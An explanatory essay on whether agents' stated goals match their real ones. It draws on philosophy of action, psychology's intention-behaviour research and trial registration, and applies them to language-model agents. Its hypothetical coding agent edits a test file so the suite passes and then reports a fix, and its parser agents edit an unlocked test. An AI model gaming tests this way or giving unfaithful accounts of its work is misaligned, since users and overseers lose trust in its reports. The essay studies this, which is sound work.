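# How reliably agents report their own goals, and how they rationalise actions afterwards

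## What does an agent report when it states its goal?

A statement of intention describes what the speaker is trying to do, or was trying to do. Courts and doctors rely on such statements, as does anyone who asks a friend "why did you do that?", and mostly people take the speaker's word. Since at least Descartes, most philosophers have held that people know their own minds differently from the way they know the rest of the world, but psychologists have since run experiments that cast doubt on this view. The reliability of such statements is now a question for software too, because companies run language models as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, and these agents write out plans that look very much like statements of intention.

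### One window, two goals

Anna has been listening to a colleague for an hour. She gets up and opens the window. "Why did you do that?" he asks. "For some fresh air," she says. The room is stuffy, but she had also been hoping he would stop talking, and he did when she stood up.

Her goal is the state of affairs she is trying to bring about, such as cooler air or an end to the conversation. Her plan is the series of steps she means to take to get there. The early steps are the same for both goals, so her colleague cannot tell which goal she has by watching her cross the room. Her motivating reason is the consideration that actually led her to act, such as the room being stuffy or her colleague bringing up his divorce again. A justification is a consideration that counts in favour of opening the window, whether or not it led her to act. The stuffiness justifies opening the window even if she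 never thought about it.

In everyday speech, people don't separate goals from reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a goal such as growing vegetables or becoming rich motivates a person but is not a motivating reason, because it is not a consideration in the light of which she acts. This distinction is partly a stipulation, but it is useful here. When Anna says "For some fresh air", she names a goal and leaves her colleague to guess the reason. If he asked for the reason, she could give the wrong one and still be right about the goal. For example, she might blame the stuffiness when the smell of his lunch had sent her to the window.

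The same entry gives a starker example of the gap between motive and justification. A Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will also reduce child obesity. If a journalist asks why she introduced it, she can cite that benefit, which is a good reason for the tax but did not motivate her.

Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. If he gives her infidelity as his reason, he is wrong about her but still reports his own motive accurately, even if some philosophers would call a false consideration like this only an apparent reason. Facts the agent never considered, such as a bad night's sleep, can also explain an action. "Why did you do it?" can therefore be a question about the consideration a person had in mind or about whatever caused the action, and people may be much better at answering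 one than the other.

An intention is more than a strong wish because it involves commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) cites Michael Bratman on this point, which he stressed in his work. Anna may want the conversation to end more than she wants anything else that afternoon without having decided to do anything about it. Once she decides to end it, that commitment guides what she does next. Formal definitions try to make this idea exact, but the rough version is enough to show that her answer is about something that is supposed to guide her actions.

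### Having a reason and acting on it

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything. According to the chapter *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not mean that the decision caused the kneeling. They thought that explaining an action by reasons meant showing that it made sense, given what the agent believed and wanted.

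Davidson thought that this left something out. In his theory, as Speaks (2004) sets it out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, an agent's reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Anna has two such reasons. She wants the room cooler and believes that opening the window will cool it. She also wants the conversation over and believes that getting up to open the window will end it. Either reason makes what she did reasonable, but explaining her action also requires identifying which one she acted on. A person can have a reason and perform the action, Davidson wrote, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". His solution was that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* has a similar example, in which someone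 has a favourite programme to watch but turns on the television because he is lonely and wants company.

Being caused by a want and a belief is not enough to make a movement intentional, as Davidson himself showed. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he has not let go intentionally. So the reason must cause the action "in the right way", and it is hard to say what that way is.

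Other philosophers deny that causes are needed at all. George Wilson and Carl Ginet treat purpose, the relation of doing one thing in order to bring about another, as basic, without appealing to mental states as causes. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that they and others have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal theory on different grounds. People often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions and looks like an enormous coincidence if they do not.

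The outcome of this dispute matters less for the accuracy of self-reports than the point that started it, which is that a person can have a reason for an action without acting on that reason. An opponent who explains acting on a reason by purpose can still accept this. Suppose the colleague checks that the room was stuffy and that Anna likes fresh air. He has shown that she had a good reason to open the window, but not that she opened it for that reason. An explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct, because the reasons she did not act on may be just as plausible.

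An agent may act for two reasons at once and state only one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone vacuums early in the morning because there will be no time later and also because it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If they mention only the shortage of time, their answer is true but leaves out their wish to annoy the neighbour.

Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, reports that some philosophers are struck by how directly agents seem to know their own reasons, typically in a first-personal way. Davidson agreed that people usually need no evidence to know their reasons. He thought they can be wrong, but that they rarely accept evidence against themselves. His theory makes this direct knowledge puzzling. If acting on a reason means that the reason caused the act, then Anna's "I did it for the air" is a causal claim, and people do not normally know what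 causes what without looking. Speaks finds that Davidson shows at most that such knowledge is compatible with his causal theory, and does not explain how it is possible. Arguments of this kind also cannot settle how rare mistakes about reasons are, which requires experiments.

### A special route is not the same as a reliable one

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines privileged access to one's own mind as being in a better position than anyone else to learn about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates two claims that this phrase tends to merge. The first is that people's beliefs about their own minds are especially secure. The second is that people can learn about their own minds by a method nobody else can use on them. This method is usually called introspection, though Schwitzgebel (2024) notes that no simple account of it is widely accepted.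 The working definition of introspection is learning about one's own mental states in a way that outside observers cannot.

Neither claim implies the other. Anna might have a private route to her motives that often misleads her, or she might be right about them without one. Gilbert Ryle suggested in 1949 that people know themselves better than others know them largely because they are always there to observe themselves. If Anna has climbed out of a window to escape a dozen conversations, she can infer her goal the next time she does it, just as an attentive friend could. Being right would then not be evidence that she had introspected. To show introspection, an experimenter would have to find that she knows something about herself that an observer with the same information could not have worked out.

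### Before, during and after

What can go wrong with a report depends a good deal on when the agent makes it.

An advance report, such as Anna's "I'm going to open the window", comes before the action. It usually expresses a commitment she has now and predicts what she will do. If the phone rings and she never reaches the window, the prediction was wrong, but she may well have had the intention. If she was only toying with the idea, the statement was wrong when she made it. Even when the prediction comes true, the intention may not have caused the action. Someone who says he intends to skip breakfast might skip it only because he forgot about it.

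A concurrent report is made during the action, as when a woman with her hand on a window latch says, "I'm letting some air in." It describes her present state of mind, which she can get wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kate believes her therapist when he mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, so she is wrong about an attitude she has at that moment. A concurrent report can also be right about the intention but wrong about the action, as when a man says he is walking home by the shortest way but has taken a wrong turning. Being asked for a report can also change what a person does, which psychologists call reactivity. For example, someone planning an escape may drop the plan once she has to explain it.

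Anna gives a retrospective report after the action is over, so she has to rely on memory or inference. She may remember thinking about the air. Or she may have no such memory, but see the open window, recall that the room was stuffy and conclude that she must have wanted air, just as her colleague would. She would say the same thing in either case, and it is far from obvious that she could tell whether she had remembered her goal or inferred it.

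A later report of a choice does not prove that the choice was made before the action. Treating it as proof can be called the error of deferred commitment. If Anna says that evening, "I had decided to get away from him before I stood up," she may still not have decided by then. People can act intentionally without having planned to, as when someone waves an arm on the spur of the moment. Anna may have stood up for the air, noticed on the way that he had gone quiet, and only then resolved not to sit down again.

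Evidence about one of these times does not automatically apply to another. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson presented studies in which people routinely misidentified what had influenced their judgements, and drew a very pessimistic conclusion about introspection. Wilson narrowed that conclusion in 2002, writing that people do have privileged access to the cause of a response when the conscious self causes it. The 1977 studies concerned unconscious sources of decisions, so they leave open how well people know their current state. Maja Spener has similarly argued that deliberate attention to a present experience, passive awareness of it and recollection of it should be treated as separate modes of access, each with its own weaknesses. On this view, the reliability of each mode depends on how it is used.

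### Four ways for the answer to be false

Suppose Anna opened the window solely to end the conversation. "For some fresh air" is then false, but it could be false in several ways.

Someone who gives a colleague a false reason for what she did is lying if she knows the real reason and wants to spare the colleague's feelings. If she believes the reason she gives, she is confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false account of herself. The term comes from medicine, and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, defines it as a disorder in which a patient produces a false memory without meaning to deceive. It also records the nickname "honest lying". A lecture in the University of Cape Town course *What is a Mind* extends the term to false accounts in general, and distinguishes confabulating from lying by whether the person controls the story. A liar makes it up deliberately, whereas a confabulation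 simply occurs to the person, who believes it. Both healthy people and patients can confabulate.

Rationalisation means giving a reason that makes an action look sensible but did not produce it. An agent can do this knowingly or in good faith, so Anna is rationalising in either case. Davidson used the word for any explanation of an action by reasons, including correct ones, which often causes confusion. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defends rationalisation as a useful fiction.

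Honest error is the broadest category because it includes any sincere false statement. Othello makes an honest error about Desdemona but does not confabulate, because his mistake is not about himself. People use the terms loosely in borderline cases. For example, few would call it confabulation if Anna misremembered the time she got up by a minute.

The colleague hears the same four words in every one of these cases, and he would hear them if she were telling the truth.

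### How a language-model agent produces words and actions

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context is the text available to it at any moment, which can include instructions, a user's request, documents and whatever it has written so far. The computer turns this text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations, and researchers can read and alter them. The final result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. After the words "I opened the window because", the token "it" might get 40 per cent, "I" 20 per cent and "purple" almost nothing. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context and repeats the process. With the usual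 settings each draw is partly random, so the same model can write different plans for the same task on different runs.

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The chain of thought goes into the context like any other text, so it can influence what the model writes afterwards.

A model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, programmers put it inside a scaffold, ordinary software that connects it to other programs. They define a format for tool calls, for example a line naming a command and the file to apply it to. When the model writes a tool call, the scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The scaffold also keeps an action log, a record of the commands it ran and their results.

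Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The model writes that the program handles dates incorrectly and that it will fix this. It then writes tool calls that change two files and rerun the tests, with some reasoning between the calls. The tests pass, and the model writes a summary stating that it has fixed the date fault. The opening plan is an advance report, the reasoning between the tool calls is a concurrent report, and the summary is a retrospective report. The model generated all three as text, one token at a time, and it would have generated a goal log the same way if the developers had asked the agent to keep a running record of what it was trying to achieve.

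The action log, which the model did not write, shows that the agent changed two files, one of which contained the test. The agent may have corrected a faulty test, or it may have weakened a sound one so that the program would pass. The log does not show the purpose of the change, so the user is in much the same position as Anna's colleague looking at the open window.

Calling a statement a lie or a confabulation assumes that the speaker could be sincere, and people dispute whether a language model can be. Researchers therefore often ask about faithfulness instead, the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the output or action. A model can also summarise its actions accurately without introspection. The plan and the results of the tool calls are normally still in the context when it writes the summary, so it can draw on them much as another model could if given the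 same text.

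## How can a stated goal be tested against the real one?

To check an agent's stated purpose, a user needs a fact about the agent that makes the statement true or false. The user whose agent changed a test file cannot get that fact by asking again, because the agent would only produce another statement. One candidate for such a fact is what the agent would have done in different circumstances. If the room had been fresh, Anna would have stayed in her chair if she opened the window only for the air, but she would have got up anyway if she only wanted to end the conversation.

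### Guaranteeing the outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turned this idea into a definition. Its agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and a utility function, which gives a number for how much the agent values each way things could turn out. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. Roughly, it intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

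The exact definition compares the chosen action with a reference set of other actions the agent could have taken. Pick some outcomes and hold them at the values the chosen action would have given them. The agent intended to affect those outcomes if

1. some action in the reference set now has at least as high an expected utility as the chosen action, and
2. no smaller selection of those outcomes would have been enough to bring this about.

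The second condition excludes side effects from what an agent is said to intend. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would also stop him, but guaranteeing the money alone is enough, so condition 2 excludes the car.

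Guaranteeing a single outcome is sometimes not enough to show what an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb to kill two people and values each death at 50 units. If one of them were certain to die of a heart attack, he would still plant it to kill the other. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

### Two agents with the same log entry

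Suppose two software agents each face a program with a broken parser, the component that turns incoming text into a form the rest of the program can use. As a result, one of the program's tests fails. Having every test pass is worth 10 to each agent. Repairing the parser subtracts 4 from that value, and editing the test so that it passes subtracts 1. A repaired parser is worth a further *v* in itself, which is 0 for the first agent and 5 for the second. Both agents know exactly what each action will do.

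| Situation | First agent (*v* = 0) | Second agent (*v* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Test file locked | repair 6, do nothing 0 | repair 11, do nothing 0 |
| Green suite guaranteed | repair 6, do nothing 10 | repair 11, do nothing 10 |
| Test file unlocked | repair 6, edit test 9 | repair 11, edit test 9 |

While the test file is locked, both agents repair the parser and write "repair the parser" in their goal logs, but the first wants the tests to pass and the second wants the parser to work. If someone guarantees that the test suite will pass, the first agent stops and the second keeps repairing the parser. If someone unlocks the file instead, the first edits the test and the second still repairs the parser.

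Under the published definition, the first agent intends to make the test suite pass. Whether it also intends to repair the parser depends on the causal model. If the repair causes the suite to pass, then guaranteeing the repair also guarantees a passing suite, and the agent can stop. It therefore intends the repair as a means, and its log entry is true but omits the goal behind the repair. If the repair and the passing suite are separate effects of the agent's work in the model, a guaranteed repair without a passing suite is worth nothing to this agent, so it intends only the passing suite.

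The second agent exposes a weakness in the definition. When the repair and the green suite are separate effects, the agent intends both, because guaranteeing only one would give it 10 or 5, less than the 11 it gets by working. But if the repair turns the suite green, guaranteeing the repair alone gives the agent 15, so condition 2 rules out the green suite as an intended outcome, even though the agent values it at 10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with a student whose good grades will get her a job. She values both, yet under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. They fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, separate from the grades that produce it. Adding a separate variable for the benefit of having a working parser likewise makes the green suite an intended outcome again. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention under this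 definition depends on the choice of model.

The second agent's reason for the repair also depends on which alternative we compare it with. Once the file is unlocked, the agent could make the tests pass by editing the test, so its only reason to repair the parser instead is to have a working parser. If the alternative is doing nothing, it may also be repairing the parser to make the tests pass.

The two checks can also miss a weak preference, because each shows only whether the parser matters enough to change a particular decision. An agent with *v* = 2 would stop if the suite were guaranteed (8 for repairing against 10 for stopping) and would edit an unlocked test (8 for repairing against 9 for editing), as would the agent that places no value on the parser. At *v* = 3.5 the checks give different results, since the agent prefers repairing to editing (9.5 against 9) but stops when the suite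 is guaranteed (9.5 against 10).

### Testing the agent instead of its beliefs

Ward and colleagues adapted the definition to AI systems. Their version involves guaranteeing particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence. They show why this matters with a recommendation algorithm that gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot cause. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a specific result, that result must be the best one the agent considers possible, so the algorithm would count as intending the accidental viewing but not the viewing it brings about.

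Nobody can simply read a language model's beliefs and utilities from its activations, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. The researcher fixes an outcome in the environment and observes whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the agent intended that outcome, subject again to a condition that excludes unnecessary extras. They prove that the behavioural and belief-based definitions agree if the agent picks the best policy under every such change and switches only when the new policy is strictly better. The parser agents meet these conditions by construction, but a real language model meets them approximately at best.

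A 2024 illustration of the method used GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. Told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but kept trying when the user said "apple" instead. A second example was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the test's logic, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have alerted the model to what it was translating or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A change to the prompt tests an intention only if it guarantees the outcome and leaves everything else the same, which is difficult to do in words.

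### Scoring behaviour against a goal

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures evidence of intention on a scale. His method needs a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions and the probability of each result, along with the rule by which the agent picks actions. From these a computer can work out the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching a goal that any permitted rule could achieve, P_max and P_min, and the agent's own probability, P_agent. The difference P_max − P_min is its agency, or how much its choices matter. The intention quotient is

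(P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min),

so it runs from 0 for an agent that does everything possible to avoid the goal to 1 for one that does everything possible to reach it.

Cano Córdoba tried this on a simulated car that had hit a pedestrian. Over the actual sequence of events, the car's intention quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18 because a wet road and a parked truck left it little choice. He therefore varied the road, the visibility and the pedestrian's behaviour. After 20 variations, the quotient was 0.84 and agency had reached 0.50, enough to count as evidence of intent under the thresholds he had set. This was correct, since he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. A reckless car that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, and a cautious one scored 0.14.

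With the test file locked, both parser agents score 1 for the green suite and 1 for the repaired parser. Unlocking the file lowers the first agent's score for the repaired parser to 0, so this test also depends mostly on varying the situation. Even with the file unlocked, the second agent scores the same as one that values only the parser. The quotient also leaves out the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80, and so looks as if it is speeding on purpose in slow zones.

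### Four tests of what people and models report

These methods identify a goal without using the agent's statement, so researchers can compare the statement with the result. Experimenters who study people have no table of utilities and can't put the same person through the same moment twice, so they have developed less direct designs. Researchers have since applied versions of these designs to language models.

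One test is to change a hidden cause and see whether people mention it when they explain their choice. Suppose 40 of 100 shoppers choose the left-hand of two identical shirts, and 60 of another 100 do so after the experimenter moves a lamp. None of the 60 mentions the lamp. If the lamp put nobody off, it swayed about 20 of them, and the other 40 would have picked that shirt anyway. Some of their explanations are therefore incomplete, but the experimenter can't tell which. Someone asked for her reasons may also describe only what she considered and leave out a cause she never thought about, which is different from denying that it affected her. With a language model, the experimenter can run the same question many times with and without a hint to measure the hint's effect on that question.

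Mentioning the cause doesn't prove introspection, since the speaker may have guessed it. Experimenters can make guessing easier to detect with sham trials, in which they ask about a change that never happened. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), where researchers secretly altered models' internal computations, one model reported no change on all 94 scorable trials with an alteration and all 96 without one, so it was right about half the time only because it always gave the same answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel used a different control in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without altering its activations directly. Four models often reported tampering in this condition too, so they may have been responding to anything unusual rather than to tampering specifically. Asking a question can also change the result.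 In *Don't Ask* (2026), asking a model for a rating shifted the internal state that the researchers were measuring.

A second design swaps the outcome. A man chooses one of two flats from their descriptions, and the experimenter secretly hands him the other description and asks why he chose it. If he says "the balcony" and only the rejected flat has one, the balcony cannot be the reason for his choice. This shows that he can give a sincere-sounding reason without knowing the real one, but not that he invents reasons when nobody has tricked him. He may also have forgotten the details, been too polite to object, or come to like the other flat while reading about it. The design tests less in a language model. If researchers edit the record of its choice and the computer processes the edited text afresh, the model has no memory of the original choice to consult. At most, it could detect that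 it would be unlikely to make the recorded choice.

Researchers can also infer a person's or model's goal from many choices and compare it with the reported one. They describe each option by attributes such as rent and floor area, and find the weights that best predict the choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained language models to choose on behalf of invented characters with randomly generated weights, which the models never saw stated. They then asked the models for the weights, and after further training the answers were about as accurate as people's. Because the weights were random, common sense about what people usually want would not have produced the right answers. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same set-up and measures the faithfulness of a report by its correlation with the weights the model actually used. A separate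 correlation measures how closely the model's choices follow the intended weights.

Reported weights can correlate highly with the fitted ones and still be wrong. If the fitted weights are 4, 2 and −2 and the reported ones are 7, 5 and 1, the correlation is perfect, but the third reported weight has the wrong sign. The fitted weights can also mislead. If larger flats always cost more, the choices may not show whether someone is paying for space or avoiding cheap buildings. And weights fitted to a hundred choices describe a tendency, which may not explain any single choice. For the parser agents, a tendency would be quite informative. With the file unlocked, the first agent switches to editing the test once a repair costs more than 1, and the second once it costs more than 6. Subtracting the cost of editing from each threshold gives that agent's *v* exactly, and one could compare this with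 what the agent reports.

The remaining design tests for introspection by comparing the agent's accuracy with that of an outside observer who has the same information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether the answers 21 models gave about sentences matched each model's own measured preferences better than they matched those of a similar model. Singh and colleagues used a much simpler observer, a basic classifier given only the input text. In some experiments, it did as well as models that had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations.

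An agent that is more accurate than the observer must have an advantage, but this could be a better memory of events or a head start in training. The agent may also work out its answer by simulating what it would do. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility about a 2024 experiment by Binder and others, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than equally informed outside models did. They argue that strict introspection also requires the model to represent its own states, which greater accuracy alone can't establish. A tie is also easy to over-interpret, because the agent and the observer may both be right. A user reading a goal log might be satisfied with an accurate statement, but the statement would add nothing if an observer could work out the goal equally well from the action log.

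## Does stating a goal in advance predict or change what people do?

An advance report is easy to check against what happens next. If Anna says on Monday that she will run on Thursday, her colleague can find out on Friday whether she did. Psychologists have run this check on many thousands of people, mostly for exercise, diet, medical screening and other health behaviours. They have learned a lot about how often people do what they said they would, but less about whether people meant what they said.

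### How much behaviour follows intention

*Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined six meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. It found an average correlation of 0.42 between what people said they intended to do and what they later did, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies.

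Some of this correlation comes from people carrying on as before. If Anna runs every Thursday, she will say she intends to run this Thursday, but a friend who knew her routine could have predicted the run without asking her. In the studies that controlled for past behaviour, the correlation was only 0.22. A stated intention still adds some information to a person's track record, but a good part of its apparent predictive power comes from past behaviour that others could observe.

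A correlation also can't show that the intention produced the action. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, and in which the treatment strengthened intentions. They measured effects by *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but outdid only about 64 per cent of them in behaviour. Both figures would be 50 per cent if the treatments had no effect.

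Even 0.36 probably overstates the effect of intentions on behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07), but behaviour still changed by 0.20. The treatments must have worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they could do the thing in question. However, behaviour tended to change more in experiments where intentions changed more, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two effects, which is hard to explain if intentions have no effect.

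Later reviews disagree about the size of the shortfall. Conner and Norman cite a 2012 review of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which a change of 0.45 in intention went with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. A 2016 review of 25 experiments on activity and diet found changes of 0.64 in intention and 0.41 in behaviour.

People act on their intentions about half the time, according to *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016). Mismatches between intention and action come mainly from people who meant to act and didn't, and much less from people who acted without having meant to.

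### Dropped, forgotten or never meant

People can forget an intention within seconds. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when something else was competing for their attention. Other people remember but have second thoughts when it is time to act. They may have made the plan when they were calm or well fed, without allowing for how they would feel later, or they may find an excuse to do something more pleasant.

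Habit can also keep people from acting on their intentions. When someone has done a thing often enough in the same place, being there can set off the action whatever she intends. But experience also makes intentions steadier. Sheeran and Webb report evidence that intentions predict behaviour better as people gain experience, up to a point, and then worse as habit takes over.

Intentions that have stayed stable so far are the most likely to last. Researchers measure stability by asking the same question twice, some time apart. In a 2007 study by Mark Conner and Gaston Godin, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with relatively stable answers and 0.27 among those with relatively unstable ones. Stability is also a better guide than how certain people say they are. If Anna says on Monday that she will run on Thursday, her colleague would do better to ask again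 on Wednesday than to ask on Monday how sure she is.

Suppose Anna says she will run on Thursday, but she doesn't. She may still have reported her intention accurately and then forgotten, decided it was too cold, or set out and turned back with a sore knee. Her report of her intention was false only if she had never decided to run.

People act on about half of their intentions, but the other half includes intentions they forgot or were too injured to carry out, as well as insincere ones, so the finding doesn't mean that half of their statements of intention are false. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people living in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. This weaker link isn't evidence that poorer people are less honest about their plans.

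Asking people twice only partly separates the cases. If Anna says on Wednesday that she is no longer going, she has probably changed her mind since Monday. But she may have had no settled intention on either day and given whatever answer came to her. The low correlation among people with unstable answers could arise because they dropped real intentions or because their answers never expressed much of an intention, and we can't tell which from Conner and Godin's figures. The same doubt applies to an AI agent that writes a plan and then does something else.

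### Asking people what they will do

Asking Anna the question might itself make her more likely to run, by reminding her that she wants to or by making her feel bad about last week. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect, or sometimes the mere-measurement effect. It is a form of reactivity, in which measuring something changes it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent.

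The effect in this example is unusually large. Across 116 tests, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, which inflates the published average. To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, a method that estimates which studies are missing from the asymmetry of the published results and adds them in. Adding 18 studies this way lowered the effect to 0.15. The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than outside them (0.17), and it shrank as more time passed between the question and the behaviour.

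The wording of the question may matter. Asking people to predict what they would do had an effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended to do had an effect of 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero. The difference between the two effects was not statistically reliable, so it is only weak evidence that wording matters. If the difference is real, it may be because predicting makes people consider whether they can do something as well as whether they want to.

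Five years later, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants and found a still smaller average effect of 0.06. In the six trials where the researchers had preregistered their protocol, meaning that they had put their plan on record beforehand, the average effect was −0.02, compared with 0.09 in the other 37.

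The six preregistered trials are weak evidence that the effect exists only where researchers can choose which results to report, because their results varied widely and a single trial on bowel-cancer screening supplied about two-thirds of their participants. When Miles and colleagues kept only the trials with a low risk of bias on a standard checklist, the effect was still 0.07. They regard it as real but small and inconsistent, which seems fair, though the preregistered trials leave room for doubt. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to know what a person intends, since asking on a form is unlikely to change the intention much. The same can't be assumed when people have to explain themselves in the middle of a task.

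Announcing a goal can make people less likely to pursue it. Sheeran and Webb cite work from 2009 on intentions that serve an identity, such as being a good lawyer. People were less likely to carry out such an intention when others took notice of it, apparently because the attention made them feel they were already the person they wanted to be.

### Planning when and how

When Anna says "I intend to run more," she doesn't specify when she will run or what she will do if it rains. Peter Gollwitzer proposed settling such details in advance with an if-then plan, also called an implementation intention. Anna's might be "If I get home before seven on Thursday, then I will put on my running shoes." The idea is that she will notice the moment when it arrives and act almost automatically, without having to decide again.

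*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of whether planning how to act on a goal helps people achieve it, and found an effect size of 0.65. This is large given that the plans were compared with ordinary intentions, not with having no goal.

A much larger meta-analysis has since lowered expectations. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests and found average effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. The Behavioral Scientist's online reference entry, *implementation intentions*, gives the overall average as 0.36 and the figure for behaviour as 0.27, the bottom of that range. It also reports that correcting for publication bias with trim-and-fill leaves the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35, while a Bayesian method cuts it to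 0.15. The entry is a secondary source, but if its figures are right, the estimated benefit of planning depends heavily on what one assumes about unpublished studies.

The plans helped more when people used the full if-then format, rehearsed the plan and were highly motivated to begin with. This last condition suggests that plans mostly help people carry out intentions they already have.

Monitoring progress towards a goal also changes behaviour. Sheeran and Webb report a 2016 meta-analysis of 138 interventions that got people to monitor their progress, for example with a food diary. The interventions greatly increased monitoring (effect size 1.98) and changed behaviour (effect size 0.40). The effect was larger when people physically wrote their progress down or made it public. Few people monitor their progress unprompted. Many avoid checking their bank balance or keeping track of what they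 eat, perhaps because they would rather not know.

These results make it harder to use a written goal as evidence of what someone already intended. Suppose Anna had no plans for Thursday until a researcher asked her to write some down. She wrote "run", and on Thursday she ran. Her note matches what she did and may have caused it, but it would be wrong to infer that she was planning a run before the researcher asked. The more a written goal influences behaviour, the less a match between the goal and the behaviour shows about what the person would have done without writing it.

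### When researchers register their aims

The closest thing people have to a goal log is probably the registration of a scientific study. Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers are supposed to list in a public registry what they will measure, including the primary outcome, which is the main result they will use to judge the treatment. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking positive by luck. The chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the paper presents that outcome as the one the trial set out to test, readers will mistake a fluke for a successful prediction. This is called outcome switching, and readers can detect it by comparing the paper with the registration.

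Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, checked whether the published outcomes of 323 trials matched the registered ones. They could properly compare only 147, because the trial researchers had registered the others too late, too vaguely or not at all. In 46 of the 147, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. They could tell what the change favoured in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

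A registration can be truthful even if the researchers later change the outcome they measure. They may have intended to measure pain after twelve weeks and then found that half of their patients had moved away, which they can explain in the paper. But if they write that they had always meant to measure pain after four weeks, they are giving a false account of an aim they had stated truthfully in advance. Readers can find this out by checking the registry, which holds a dated copy that the researchers cannot quietly rewrite.

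Registering outcomes in advance reveals later changes only if someone compares the paper with the registration. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registrations or protocols. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned primary outcomes, and each added about five outcomes without declaring that they were new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

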